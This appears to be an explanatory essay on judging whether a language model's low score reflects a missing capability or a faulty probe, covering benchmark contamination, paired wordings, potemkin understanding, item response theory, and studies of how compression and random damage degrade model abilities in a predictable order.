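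Models can also pass items because they saw related material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another problem and its official fix from the problem's ID alone. A model with this kind of exposure may pass a public probe and fail a new probe of the same skill, in which case the result on the new probe is the accurate one.

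OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

### Competence and performance

Suppose that the items are sound and the gap is real. Some researchers would conclude that the model lacks the ability and passed the easier probe in some other way. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the *robustness strategy*. They set it out roughly as follows:

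1. If a model has a capability, it should do well on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare the model to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably wonder whether the student had memorised the answers.

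The usual reply uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, the knowledge and inferential abilities that someone has, and *performance*, what they do on a given occasion. People who know the rules of their language still make mistakes when distracted. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020, and Millière and Rathkopf applied it to language models in 2024. Grzankowski and colleagues report that, according to Millière and Rathkopf, extra task demands, limits on computation, and interference from other mechanisms in the model could each keep a competent model from performing well.

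This reply is a reason to doubt the second step, because hardly any task depends on one capability alone. For a long time, language models were bad at counting the letter r in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so a wrong answer need not mean that it can't count. Grzankowski and colleagues liken this to a problem of perception.

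People also fail in systematic ways without lacking the relevant ability. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the story is about Noah. Early or small language models often made the same mistake.

This defence can excuse any failure, because a defender who has blamed the wording can blame something else when the model fails with new wording. The defence becomes testable if the defender names the obstacle in advance and someone then removes it without helping with the ability itself. For "strawberry", an evaluator could put spaces between the letters so that each becomes a separate token. If the model still miscounts, tokens were not the whole problem. The model should also be able to count how often "red" appears in a list of whole words if tokens are the obstacle, since spelling doesn't matter there, and it should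 struggle with other tasks that depend on seeing single letters, such as reversing a word.

Each such test should change the evaluator's confidence that the obstacle caused the low score. Suppose that removing the obstacle would raise the score 90% of the time if the obstacle was to blame, and 20% of the time if it was not. If the evaluator starts at even odds and the score doesn't rise, the odds that the obstacle was to blame fall to 1 to 8. A defender whose explanations have failed three such tests has a very weak case.

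A model's written output sometimes partly shows what is getting in its way. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered definitions of software terms to make them false and asked models to judge them. Some models pointed out the error in their written reasoning and then accepted the definition anyway. In 78 cases, both models that reasoned before answering accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. The researchers suggest that broad knowledge lets a model fill in missing words without noticing, much as people do in the Moses illusion, when they answer how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark even though the ark was Noah's.

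However, some of those items may be faulty. One original definition describes an interactive system in which the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialogue. The altered version omits "between the user and the system". Few readers would call the altered version false, and the researchers concede that it remains plausible.

### Two wordings of one question

An evaluator can test for sensitivity to wording by asking every question in two wordings. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle gives, in scrambled order, statements of which person in each neighbouring pair is in front. The question is whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version has the same line and question, but replaces some statements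 like "Amy is in front of Bob" with "Bob is behind Amy" and scrambles the statements again. Jiang and Zhai used 200 pairs of puzzles at each of nine lengths, from 4 people to 1,024.

Let R be the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, D the share in which it gets both wrong, and U the share in which it gets exactly one right. These shares add up to 1. Accuracy is R + U/2, because a pair with one correct answer counts half as much as a pair with two.

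| Model and puzzles | R | D | U | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 4 people | 97.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 1,024 people | 56.8% | 10.5% | 32.7% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, all lengths | 54.6% | 12.6% | 32.9% | 71.0% |

For GPT-4.1 at 1,024 people, the study gives R = 56.8% and R + D = 67.3%. U is therefore 32.7%, and accuracy is 56.8 + 16.35, or about 73.1%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that when the model gets a question right, it gets the partner question wrong 22% of the time (16.35/73.15).

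Reporting accuracy separately for each wording can also hide the problem. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original puzzles and 72.0% on the rewritten ones, which suggests that wording doesn't affect its performance. But it got only the original right in 278 pairs and only the rewritten version right in 314, and these differences nearly cancel out. Checking that the two answers agree isn't enough either. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, answered "yes" to almost everything, so its answers matched in 75% of the pairs with eight people even though its accuracy was only about 57%.

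A model's output is partly random, so it sometimes gives contradictory answers to the same prompt. Jiang and Zhai checked this by sending the original puzzles again. Over all lengths, GPT-4.1's answers matched 96.4% of the time on identical prompts and 87.9% across the two wordings, so the wording does affect the answers. Because both figures pool all lengths, we can't tell from them how much of the 32.7% at 1,024 people is random.

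Scrambling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Reversing the phrasing of every statement as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2, so the reversed phrasing caused most of the drop. The puzzle doesn't require a long chain of reasoning, so these results don't show that the models can't follow one. Each person at an end of the line appears in only one statement. If Amy appears only once, in a statement that puts her in front of her neighbour, she must be at the front of the whole line. It is unclear why the reversed phrasing lowered accuracy, but the models may have misread "behind" or failed to find one useful sentence among a thousand.

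These results come from models that did little or no reasoning before answering. A later model, GPT-5.4, scored 77.1% on the original puzzles without reasoning. With high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% on the originals and 99.4% on the rewritten ones, so its failures without reasoning were not due to a missing ability, at least on puzzles with up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people and a different pattern of rewording, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the rewritten puzzles, still at high effort.

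Passing both versions does not prove that a model has the ability either. An earlier edition of the puzzles accidentally listed the names in the order the people stood. After further training on those puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B scored 100.0% and 99.9% on the two wordings. When Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names, its scores fell to 62.3% and 66.1%, a few points better than before the training. Both wordings had listed the names in order, so a model could pass both by reading the answer from the list.

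### Potemkin understanding

A model can also explain an idea correctly but fail to use it. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when asked to complete an ABAB poem, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "potemkin understanding", after the legend of Potemkin's sham villages.

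Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, which the researchers call a *keystone*, that nobody with one of these misunderstandings would answer perfectly.

An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if every human interpretation that matches f* on S matches it everywhere, and no smaller subset of S has this property. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches f* on S but differs somewhere else. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, a model's passing an exam written for people doesn't show that it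 understands the subject.

The experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then asked each model to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write new examples, and to edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When the definition was right, the failure rates were 0.40 for writing, 0.40 for editing and 0.55 for judging. The judging rate is scaled so that 1 means guessing, so the models judged wrongly about 27.5% of the time.

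The error rate for writing and editing was probably 40%. Mancoridis and colleagues say that they rescaled only tasks with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and the caption to their results mentions only judging. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 20% because it halves all three rates to correct for the scale, which it says inflates them.

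The post's better objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people, and students do memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that, in their view, no person who understood the concept would make. This is persuasive when a model fails to rhyme, but less so for the psychology questions, which use 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled the posts, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with those labels.

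Without human results, the experiment shows a single dissociation, which may arise because applying a concept is harder than defining it. The researchers did not look for the reverse case, a model that can use a concept but not define it. They tried a stricter keystone that required some correct judgements as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. So a definition alone was not an unusually weak test, but a difference in difficulty could still explain the result.

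Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, and those of o3-mini, which reasons before answering, less than 2%. As with the paired puzzles, a model may be wrong in the same way twice, so this kind of consistency doesn't guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, was more consistent than DeepSeek-V3, yet it failed 52% of the editing questions while V3 failed 36%.

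In a more general test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded their own answers. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the test also counts random errors in answering or grading as misunderstanding, so the bound holds only if such errors are rare.

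### Item response theory and differential item functioning

Exam designers have long had to work out whether a low score reflects a hard question or a weak student. Evaluators face the same problem when they break down a model's score by topic. Bohacek and colleagues cite an analysis of the mathematics benchmark MATH in which the model scored 54% overall and between 27% and 74% on individual topics. That range could reflect differences in topic difficulty more than any peculiarity of the model.

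*Item response theory* estimates the difficulty of each item and the level of each test-taker together, from a table of who got what right. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's level, b is the item's difficulty, and s says how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers. If θ equals b, P is 0.5. With s = 1, a model 1.5 units above an item's difficulty has an 82% chance of getting it right.

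The evaluator can add up these probabilities for a whole probe. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on each of 25 items but gets only 15 right. The expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of 2, so the result is 2.5 standard deviations below expectation. This is much more informative than a raw score of 60% because it accounts for the difficulty of the items. Multiple comparisons are still a problem, since one such result among twenty probes would not be very surprising.

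*Differential item functioning* is a related idea from research on fair testing. An item shows it when test-takers at the same overall level have different chances of answering correctly depending on their group. In the Mantel-Haenszel method, a researcher sorts test-takers into bands by overall score and compares the groups within each band. If 40 of 50 people in one group and 25 of 50 in the other pass an item in one band, their odds of passing are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the odds ratio is 4. The researcher then combines the ratios from all the bands. For language models, the groups might be compressed and uncompressed models.

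Jiang and Zhai's results allow a rough version of this comparison with two models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored almost the same on the original front-and-behind puzzles, at 93.1% and 94.1%. When the puzzles used "left" and "right" instead, GPT-5 scored 80.4% and GPT-4.1 only 70.9%, below even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. With 1,800 puzzles per model, the new gap is almost seven standard errors. GPT-4.1's low score may reflect a tendency to answer "yes" rather than trouble with left and right. It answered "yes" to 78% of these puzzles, although "yes" was correct for only half, which implies that it got about 99% of the "yes" puzzles right and 43% of the "no" puzzles. Its accuracy rose to 83.8% on the rewritten left-and-right puzzles.

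These methods can show that a model does worse on certain items than its level predicts, but not why. The item may be faulty, the model may lean towards one answer, or it may actually lack a capability. Unexpected passes deserve the same attention. For example, the nearly impossible programming problems that GPT-5.2 solved because of exposure in training would stand out in such an analysis.

The evaluator should estimate the model's overall level without the suspect items. Otherwise a large weakness lowers the estimate, which makes the weakness look smaller and the model's other results look surprisingly good. Estimates of item difficulty also need many test-takers. A hundred language models are a poorer sample than a hundred students, because many of the models derive from the same few models or were trained on much the same text.

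### The general factor across models

Models that do well on one broad benchmark usually do well on others. Statisticians summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single number for each model that predicts much of its performance across tests. The stronger this factor, the more surprising it is when a model that does well elsewhere does badly on one probe.

Suppose that models' scores on a probe have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the general factor. Scores will scatter around the values predicted from that factor with a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 6.5 points. A model that falls 20 points short is about three standard deviations below its predicted score, so chance is a poor explanation. With a correlation of 0.5, the scatter would be 13 points and the same shortfall, at about 1.5 standard deviations, would be fairly ordinary. If the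 probe has only 100 items, sampling error accounts for about half the variance around the prediction in the first case, so a longer probe would make a real outlier easier to detect.

Narrow probes may follow the general factor much less closely than broad benchmarks do. Across Jiang and Zhai's six main models, scores on the original front-and-behind and left-and-right puzzles correlate at only about 0.56, although the puzzles have identical logic. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but it would be rash to assume that two probes correlate at 0.9 just because they test the same rule.

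An outlier also may not be damaged. Its developer may have trained it heavily on code and hardly at all on chemistry, so it scores poorly on chemistry because it learned little of it in the first place. A general factor also does not show that different abilities share a mechanism inside a model. Developers who use more computing power and data tend to improve all abilities at once, which would produce a strong correlation between abilities across models even if each ability had its own mechanism. To find out which abilities decline together within a single model, researchers have to damage that model and observe the effects.

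## Damaging the whole model by degrees

Compression rarely lowers all of a model's scores equally. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) restricted the layer weights of a small Qwen model to three values. The model kept 89% of its original accuracy on one task and 55% on another. To tell whether a compressed model has lost a particular ability, an evaluator needs to know how uneven its scores would be if the damage targeted no specific ability.

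Researchers can measure how general degradation affects each probe by randomly damaging copies of a model by increasing amounts and recording how fast each probe's score falls. If the probes always fail in the same order, an evaluator can predict how general degradation will affect each one. When a probe's score has fallen much further than predicted, the model may have lost a specific capability.

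### Eight models and seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Four came from the Qwen2.5 family and the others from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families. Four of the seven kinds of damage were random:

- adding noise to the weights
- setting some of the weights to zero
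- silencing some of the hidden units
- removing whole layers, but never the first or last.

The other three were compression methods that developers use to make models cheaper to run. Wanda and SparseGPT prune a model by removing the weights that seem to matter least. GPTQ quantizes a model, storing each weight with fewer bits. All three use a sample of ordinary web text to limit the damage, so they could have preserved the abilities needed to predict that text and damaged others.

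Wang and Bagci applied each type of damage at a range of doses, from one that barely lowered the average score to one that nearly destroyed it. They repeated each random type with three seeds and evaluated more than 1,100 conditions in all.

The 16 tasks had 300 items each. Six of the tasks were adding two numbers, adding three, adding four, naming capital cities, looking up a code in a list, and copying a nonsense word. The other ten came from public benchmarks of school science, common sense and similar subjects. Each task had four answer formats, making 64 probes. Wang and Bagci left out any probe on which the undamaged model scored too close to chance.

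They also wrote down their predictions, pass marks and analysis scripts in advance, a practice called preregistration. This is a weaker safeguard for some later tests, which used existing model outputs. For example, they had seen the correlations between random damage and compression before registering their predictions of accuracy.

### One strength of damage and many exponents

Suppose that each small increase in damage removes a fixed fraction of whatever ability is left. Let h be the strength of the damage so far, and let c be the chance-corrected score, which starts at 1. If a probe loses a fraction n × Δh of its remaining score in each small step Δh, then dividing the damage into N equal steps gives

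c = (1 − nh/N)^N

As the steps get smaller, this approaches

c = e^(−nh)

The number n is the probe's *fragility exponent*. Wang and Bagci fitted one value of h to each dose of damage and one value of n to each probe. Three probes with different exponents would fare as follows:

| Fragility exponent | Score left at h = 0.7 | Score left at h = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
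| 2 | 25% | 6% |

All three scores at h = 0.7 result from the same damage to the whole model, but an evaluator who saw only those scores might think that something had damaged the third ability and left the first largely intact.

The exponential shape is a weaker assumption than it looks, because h can grow with the dose in any way that fits the data. The formula does assume that −ln c for one probe is a fixed multiple of −ln c for another at every dose. For instance, c for a probe with exponent 2 is always the square of c for a probe with exponent 1.

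The curves of two probes therefore never cross, although they did in the earlier example of a resource artefact. There, the ratio of the two values of −ln c rises from 0.14 under mild damage to 1.66 under severe damage, so no pair of exponents could produce that table. If a real model follows the formula closely, a double dissociation of that kind is evidence against general degradation.

Real models follow the formula fairly closely. When Wang and Bagci fitted each model and each kind of damage separately, it explained 87–95% of the variance in −ln c for noise, zeroed weights and silenced units, 74–88% for removed layers, and 70–93% for the compression methods. When they used a single exponent per probe for all seven kinds of damage, it explained 72–82% of the variance in each model, compared with 84–91% for the separate fits. Which abilities suffer most therefore depends somewhat on the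 kind of damage, but much more on the abilities themselves.

### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci compared damages by splitting each exponent into a part due to the task and a part due to the answer format. The task parts had a median correlation of 0.90 between two random damages to the same model, and medians ranging from 0.83 to 0.91 between models given the same random damage.

Compression mostly affected tasks in the same order as random damage. The task parts under Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ had a median correlation of 0.875 with those under random damage to the same model. Some of this agreement comes from a few extreme tasks. Without the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, the correlation fell to 0.73. Shuffling the task labels rarely produced a correlation above 0.18.

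Naming capitals was among the most robust tasks in every model. Questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university exam questions, were more fragile than average. Two tests of knowledge can therefore differ greatly in fragility, so it is misleading to ask whether "knowledge" survives damage. Addition became more fragile with each extra number.

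The agreement is much weaker for individual items. When Wang and Bagci compared which items survived two different instances of random damage, the correlations were only 0.17–0.33. An evaluator can therefore learn little from a damaged model getting one question wrong.

It is also unclear whether the result would hold in a model many times larger, since only four sizes were tested. In the Qwen family, the agreement between random damages fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.76 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion.

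### Answer margin

The order in which tasks fail depends largely on how much more probable the correct answers are than the wrong ones in the undamaged model. Wang and Bagci measured this by the *answer margin*, which is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the most probable wrong answer's, averaged over a task's items. If a model gives the correct answer to an item a probability of 60% and the most probable wrong answer 20%, the margin for that item is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are 90% and 1%, it is about 4.5. Both items count as correct when accuracy is measured, but it takes a much larger disturbance to change the second answer.

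Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and the margin explained a median of 63% of the variance in the task parts. Accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of seven models. Margins also account for much of the agreement between models on which tasks fail first. The correlation between different models' failure orders was 0.95. It fell to 0.68 when Wang and Bagci controlled for the margin, but only to 0.92 when they controlled for accuracy.

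They offer an explanation of how the margin could set the exponent:

1. Damage shifts an item's margin by a random amount, whose typical size σ grows with the dose.
2. The item survives if the shift does not cancel the margin. Its chance of surviving depends only on the ratio of the margin to σ, because doubling both changes nothing.
3. In the exponential formula, the loss −ln c is a product of one number for the task, n, and one for the dose, h.
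4. A function of a ratio can split into such a product only if it is a power of the ratio. So n must be proportional to μ^(−β), where μ is the task's typical margin and β is some constant.

If h grows in proportion to σ², β is 2, and doubling the margin divides the exponent by four. At h = 0.7, a task with exponent 2 would then keep 25% of its score, and a task with twice the margin, and so an exponent of 0.5, would keep 70%.

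The median estimate of β was 1.95, but the estimates for single models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so 2 describes the average better than it describes any particular model. The argument can also only be approximate, because if the shifts followed a normal distribution and every item in a task had the same margin, the loss would not be a power of the ratio. Wang and Bagci devised this analysis after seeing the data and label it exploratory.

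### Answer frequency

Within a task, the facts with rare answers failed first. The developers of these models do not disclose their training data, so Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appears in Dolma, an open collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. For the items that the undamaged model had answered correctly, they compared these counts with each item's survival, meaning how often the model still got it right across all the damaged conditions.

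For capitals, the number of times the country and its capital appeared together had a median correlation of 0.42 with survival, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55 across models. For SciQ, a set of science questions that the models answered in their own words, the frequency of the answer had a median correlation of 0.38. For codes that the model only had to find in the prompt, the median correlation was 0.08. The weaker correlation for codes is expected if frequency affects how well a model remembers something, since the model didn't have to remember them.

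Two of the counts for capitals were wrong. The search tool had taken only a sample of the matches, so it returned a count of zero for both Italy with Rome and Bulgaria with Sofia. After Wang and Bagci repeated the search with a higher limit, the correlation for capitals rose to 0.48.

Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between facts unexplained, but they are large enough to make it unsafe to infer from a selective failure that specific knowledge was targeted. A compressed model may be able to name the capitals of famous countries but not of obscure ones even if nothing removed the obscure ones in particular.

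### The comparison with semantic dementia

Patients with semantic dementia gradually lose their knowledge of meanings. They lose knowledge of unfamiliar things before familiar ones, and the ability to name a thing before the ability to recognise it. When they make errors, they increasingly give familiar answers. Small connectionist networks of 100 to 300 units show the same patterns after damage.

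Wang and Bagci found all three patterns in language models. Damaged models lost rare facts first, and their ability to write an answer was more fragile than their ability to choose one. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, that capital was more common in the training text than the correct one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model. When it chose a wrong answer from four options, it chose the most common of the three wrong ones 48–62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

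This drift complicates the finding about rare facts. A damaged model that falls back on common answers will sometimes be right by accident when the correct answer is common, so common facts may seem to survive better than they do. The effect is probably small for capitals. Only 2–11% of the wrong answers named another capital in the test, so the damaged models did not often guess a famous city.

The comparison relies on published descriptions of patients, and Wang and Bagci claim only that the order of loss is similar, not that the mechanism is. The similarity supports their view that what a network has learned affects the order more than where the damage falls, because it would be surprising if the order depended mainly on the details of each injury.

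### Predicting the effect of compression

If the order is stable, an evaluator should be able to measure the exponents under random damage and use them to predict what compression will do. To test this, Wang and Bagci chose four calibration tasks in advance, including a word-copying task and a set of common-sense questions. They estimated h from a compressed model's scores on these tasks, then predicted the model's accuracy on the other twelve.

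The estimate is

h = Σ nL / Σ n²

where L is −ln c for each calibration probe. With exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 and scores of 70%, 50% and 25%, this gives 3.64/5.25, or about 0.69.

The median error in the predicted accuracy was 11 to 12 percentage points, depending on the compression method. Assuming instead that every ability had declined by the same fraction gave an error of 20 to 21 points. The exponents gave better predictions than this assumption in all 23 combinations of model and method.

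Exponents taken from other model families did almost as well, with errors of 12 to 12.5 points. An evaluator could therefore make a prediction without damaging any copies of the model, but would still need to know its pre-compression accuracy on each probe. That accuracy is not available for a finished model with no earlier copy.

Random damage also predicted which facts compression would remove. A fact's survival under random damage had a median correlation of 0.69 with its survival under Wanda, 0.71 under SparseGPT and 0.58 under GPTQ. The frequency of the answer correlated with survival under compression at only 0.23 to 0.37. How well a model retains a fact evidently depends on more than how often the answer appeared in training.

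Wang and Bacgi found no reliable way to measure the damage without using questions with known answers. They tried three signals, including how much worse the model had become at predicting ordinary text. The best signal explained 38% of the variance in lost ability on a model they had not used to fit it, short of their 50% target.

### Judging one unexpectedly low score

Suppose that a compressed model keeps 70%, 50% and 25% of its original scores on three probes with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2. If a probe with exponent k keeps a fraction h^k of its score, these results imply that h is about 0.5. A chemistry probe with exponent 1 should then keep about 50%, but it keeps only 10%. Its exponent would have to be about 3.3 for the same level of damage to explain that drop.

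The evaluator should estimate h without the suspect probe, as when estimating a model's overall level. Including the chemistry score would raise the estimate of h to 0.95 and lower the expected score from 50% to 39%.

Wang and Bagci measured the variation between runs in raw accuracy, so the scores have to be converted back to that scale. When they applied the same kind of random damage twice at the same dose but with different seeds, accuracy on the same probe differed by a median of 11.7 percentage points. This is the median across combinations of model and damage, using the average difference for each combination. Both runs used the same questions, and the models always gave their most probable answer, so the difference came entirely from which weights the damage hit, and adding more questions would not reduce it.

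Whether 10% is surprisingly low depends on the kind of probe. If the chemistry questions require written answers and the undamaged model got 80% of them right, expected accuracy is 40% and actual accuracy is 8%, a shortfall of 32 points. If each question instead has two options and the undamaged model got 90% right, expected accuracy is 70% and actual accuracy is 54%, a shortfall of 16 points.

If the differences follow a bell curve, an average difference of 11.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 15. The shortfall on the written probe is then 2.2 standard deviations, and one at least that large would happen by chance about one time in 70. The shortfall on the two-option probe is 1.1 standard deviations, which would happen about one time in seven, so it is no reason to suspect a specific loss. The same standard deviation is reasonable for compressed models too, because the errors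 in predicting accuracy after compression were about as large as the differences between runs.

Even the larger shortfall is weak evidence if the evaluator picked it out from many probes.

A better check is to damage 50 copies of the reference model at random until their non-chemistry scores match the compressed model's, then count how many fall to 10% on chemistry. This doesn't require assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If no copy falls that far, general degradation is a poor explanation, but the check can't distinguish a specific loss of chemistry ability from an access failure confined to chemistry.

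### Three failed predictions

Wang and Bagci predicted that each compression method would make tasks fail in a similar order in different models, with a median correlation of at least 0.6. The median was 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. The main failure was for GPTQ, where the median was only 0.095.

This is odd, because within each model GPTQ followed the order under random damage, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.90. If each model's departures from the shared order were unrelated to the others', the correlation between models would have been about 0.4. The low figure may partly be noise, since it comes from only six pairs of models, most models had four GPTQ settings, and each setting was run once. Exponents borrowed from other families also predicted accuracy after GPTQ about as well as after pruning. Until someone repeats the test, though, an evaluator shouldn't assume that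 two quantized models will lose the same abilities first.

The second failure concerns long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on mathematical word problems with written reasoning, programming, instruction following and function calling (writing commands for other software). They compared each task's place in the order under random noise with its place under Wanda. They predicted that the place would shift by no more than 25 percentile points in at least 12 of the 16 combinations of task and model, but this held in only ten. The word problems became more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models.

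They therefore limit their claims to short answers, which excludes much of what people use language models for. If a pruned model does unexpectedly badly at long mathematical problems, an evaluator should consider both that the cause might be a specific loss and that the pruning method might be unusually damaging to long reasoning in general.

Third, Wang and Bagci predicted that the error in accuracy would be at most 10 points, and it was 11 to 12. They play this down by noting that two runs of the same random damage differ by 11.7 points, which they call the noise ceiling. But that difference includes random variation from both runs. A perfect prediction would miss only by the variation in one, so its error would be 11.7/√2, or about 8.3 points. If compression is no noisier than random damage, a perfect prediction would have met the bound, and some of the error comes from the formula or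 the estimated exponents.

### Whether obscure facts go first

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about rare knowledge. They tested three models of 8 or 9 billion weights under 11 compression methods on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions. They split the questions into three equal groups by how often people had viewed the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. For each group, they divided accuracy after compression by the original accuracy.

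The models usually stayed most accurate on popular subjects, but they kept a larger fraction of their accuracy on obscure ones in 104 of the 105 combinations of model and compression setting. The difference was small under most 4-bit quantization and large under heavy pruning. On a second set of questions, Head-to-Tail, they kept a larger fraction of their accuracy on obscure subjects in only 82 of 105 combinations.

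Wang and Bagci make two objections. The first is that the popularity of a question's subject differs from the frequency of its answer. For example, a question about an obscure village may have the answer "France". In their data on capitals, the frequency of the capital predicted survival when they held the frequency of the country constant, with correlations of 0.48–0.70, but the frequency of the country did not predict survival when they held the frequency of the capital constant. Both findings could therefore be correct if obscure subjects often have common answers.

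Their second objection is that a low original accuracy may consist largely of lucky answers. On PopQA, the undamaged Llama model got about 16% of the obscure questions right and about 46% of the popular ones. Suppose, as a rough example, that eight points in each group came from common default answers that were correct by luck, and that compression destroys half the real knowledge but leaves the defaults intact. Accuracy falls to 12% on obscure questions and 27% on popular ones. The model seems to keep 75% of its accuracy on the first group and 59% on the second, although it has lost half its knowledge of each. The defaults act like a guessing rate, and subtracting them from every score would remove the difference.

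Wang and Bagci also criticize the comparison for including facts the original model didn't know. The criticism is only partly fair, because Wu and colleagues also report how many previously correct answers the model lost in each group. After mild pruning that removed 5% of the layers, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure subjects and 38–40% of its other correct answers.

The paper's text describes this loss as a share of the previously correct answers, but its formula divides by all the questions in a group. That would make the obscure group look better simply because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The text must be right, because the loss reached 85–99% under the strongest compression, although the model had originally answered only 26% of all the questions correctly.

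Restricting the comparison to correct answers does not remove lucky guesses, so the objection about default answers still applies. But low accuracy alone cannot explain the result, because the middle group's original accuracy was close to the obscure group's, yet it lost about twice as large a share of its correct answers. To explain the result, default answers would have to be correct more often for the most obscure subjects than for moderately known ones, which is possible but untested.

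Wang and Bagci did not analyse the PopQA results, and their own evidence on subjects comes from just 78 countries. To settle the question, someone could count how often each PopQA answer appears in training text and check whether the subject's popularity still matters among equally common answers. They could also replace the subject of each question with an invented name and drop the questions to which the model still gives the same answer.

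### Knowledge kept and reasoning lost

In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression techniques and found a different imbalance, in which models keep most of their factual knowledge but lose much of their reasoning ability. When they used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge benchmarks and 40% on reasoning benchmarks.

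These percentages are raw accuracies divided by the original accuracies, with no correction for chance. The knowledge questions were multiple choice, so a model that guesses on MMLU scores about 25%. The table corrects for this in the four pruned versions of Llama, using the results of von Rad and colleagues. GSM8K needs no correction because its math word problems require written answers. The "2:4" versions also lose half their weights, but always two from every group of four.

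| Pruning method | MMLU kept, raw | MMLU kept, corrected | GSM8K kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 66% | 43% | 25% |
| Wanda 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% |
| SparseGPT | 79% | 64% | 48% |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | 46% | 9% | 12% |

In the 2:4 versions, the MMLU scores that seemed to show surviving knowledge came almost entirely from guessing. In the other two versions, knowledge still held up better than reasoning, but by less than the raw figures suggest. For Qwen 2.5 7B pruned with Wanda, the figures corrected for guessing are 90% on MMLU and 87% on GSM8K, but only 56% on a harder set of mathematical problems. The correction can also make reasoning look worse, because one of the three reasoning benchmarks was multiple choice. The pruned Llama scored 23% on it, slightly below chance, but before correction this counted as keeping 70% of its ability.

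The remaining gap fits different exponents fairly well. Wang and Bagci also found that tasks with more steps were more fragile, at least in short arithmetic. But general degradation with fixed exponents does not explain every result. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the web text that guides SparseGPT's pruning with mathematics and science questions, the pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 37% to 55%, while its knowledge scores stayed roughly the same. The choice of text can therefore change how fragile reasoning is relative to knowledge. The new text included GSM8K training questions, so some of the gain may not extend to other kinds of reasoning.

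### Damage concentrated in one region

Wang and Bagci spread their random damage through the whole model. To see whether location matters, they also removed blocks of neighbouring layers just before the last layer. The test required at least five models, but only three still had enough measurable tasks. In two of them, the order in which tasks failed correlated at about 0.53 with the order under random noise, while the orders under different random damages correlated with each other at 0.86 or more. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding correlations were −0.04 and 0.90.

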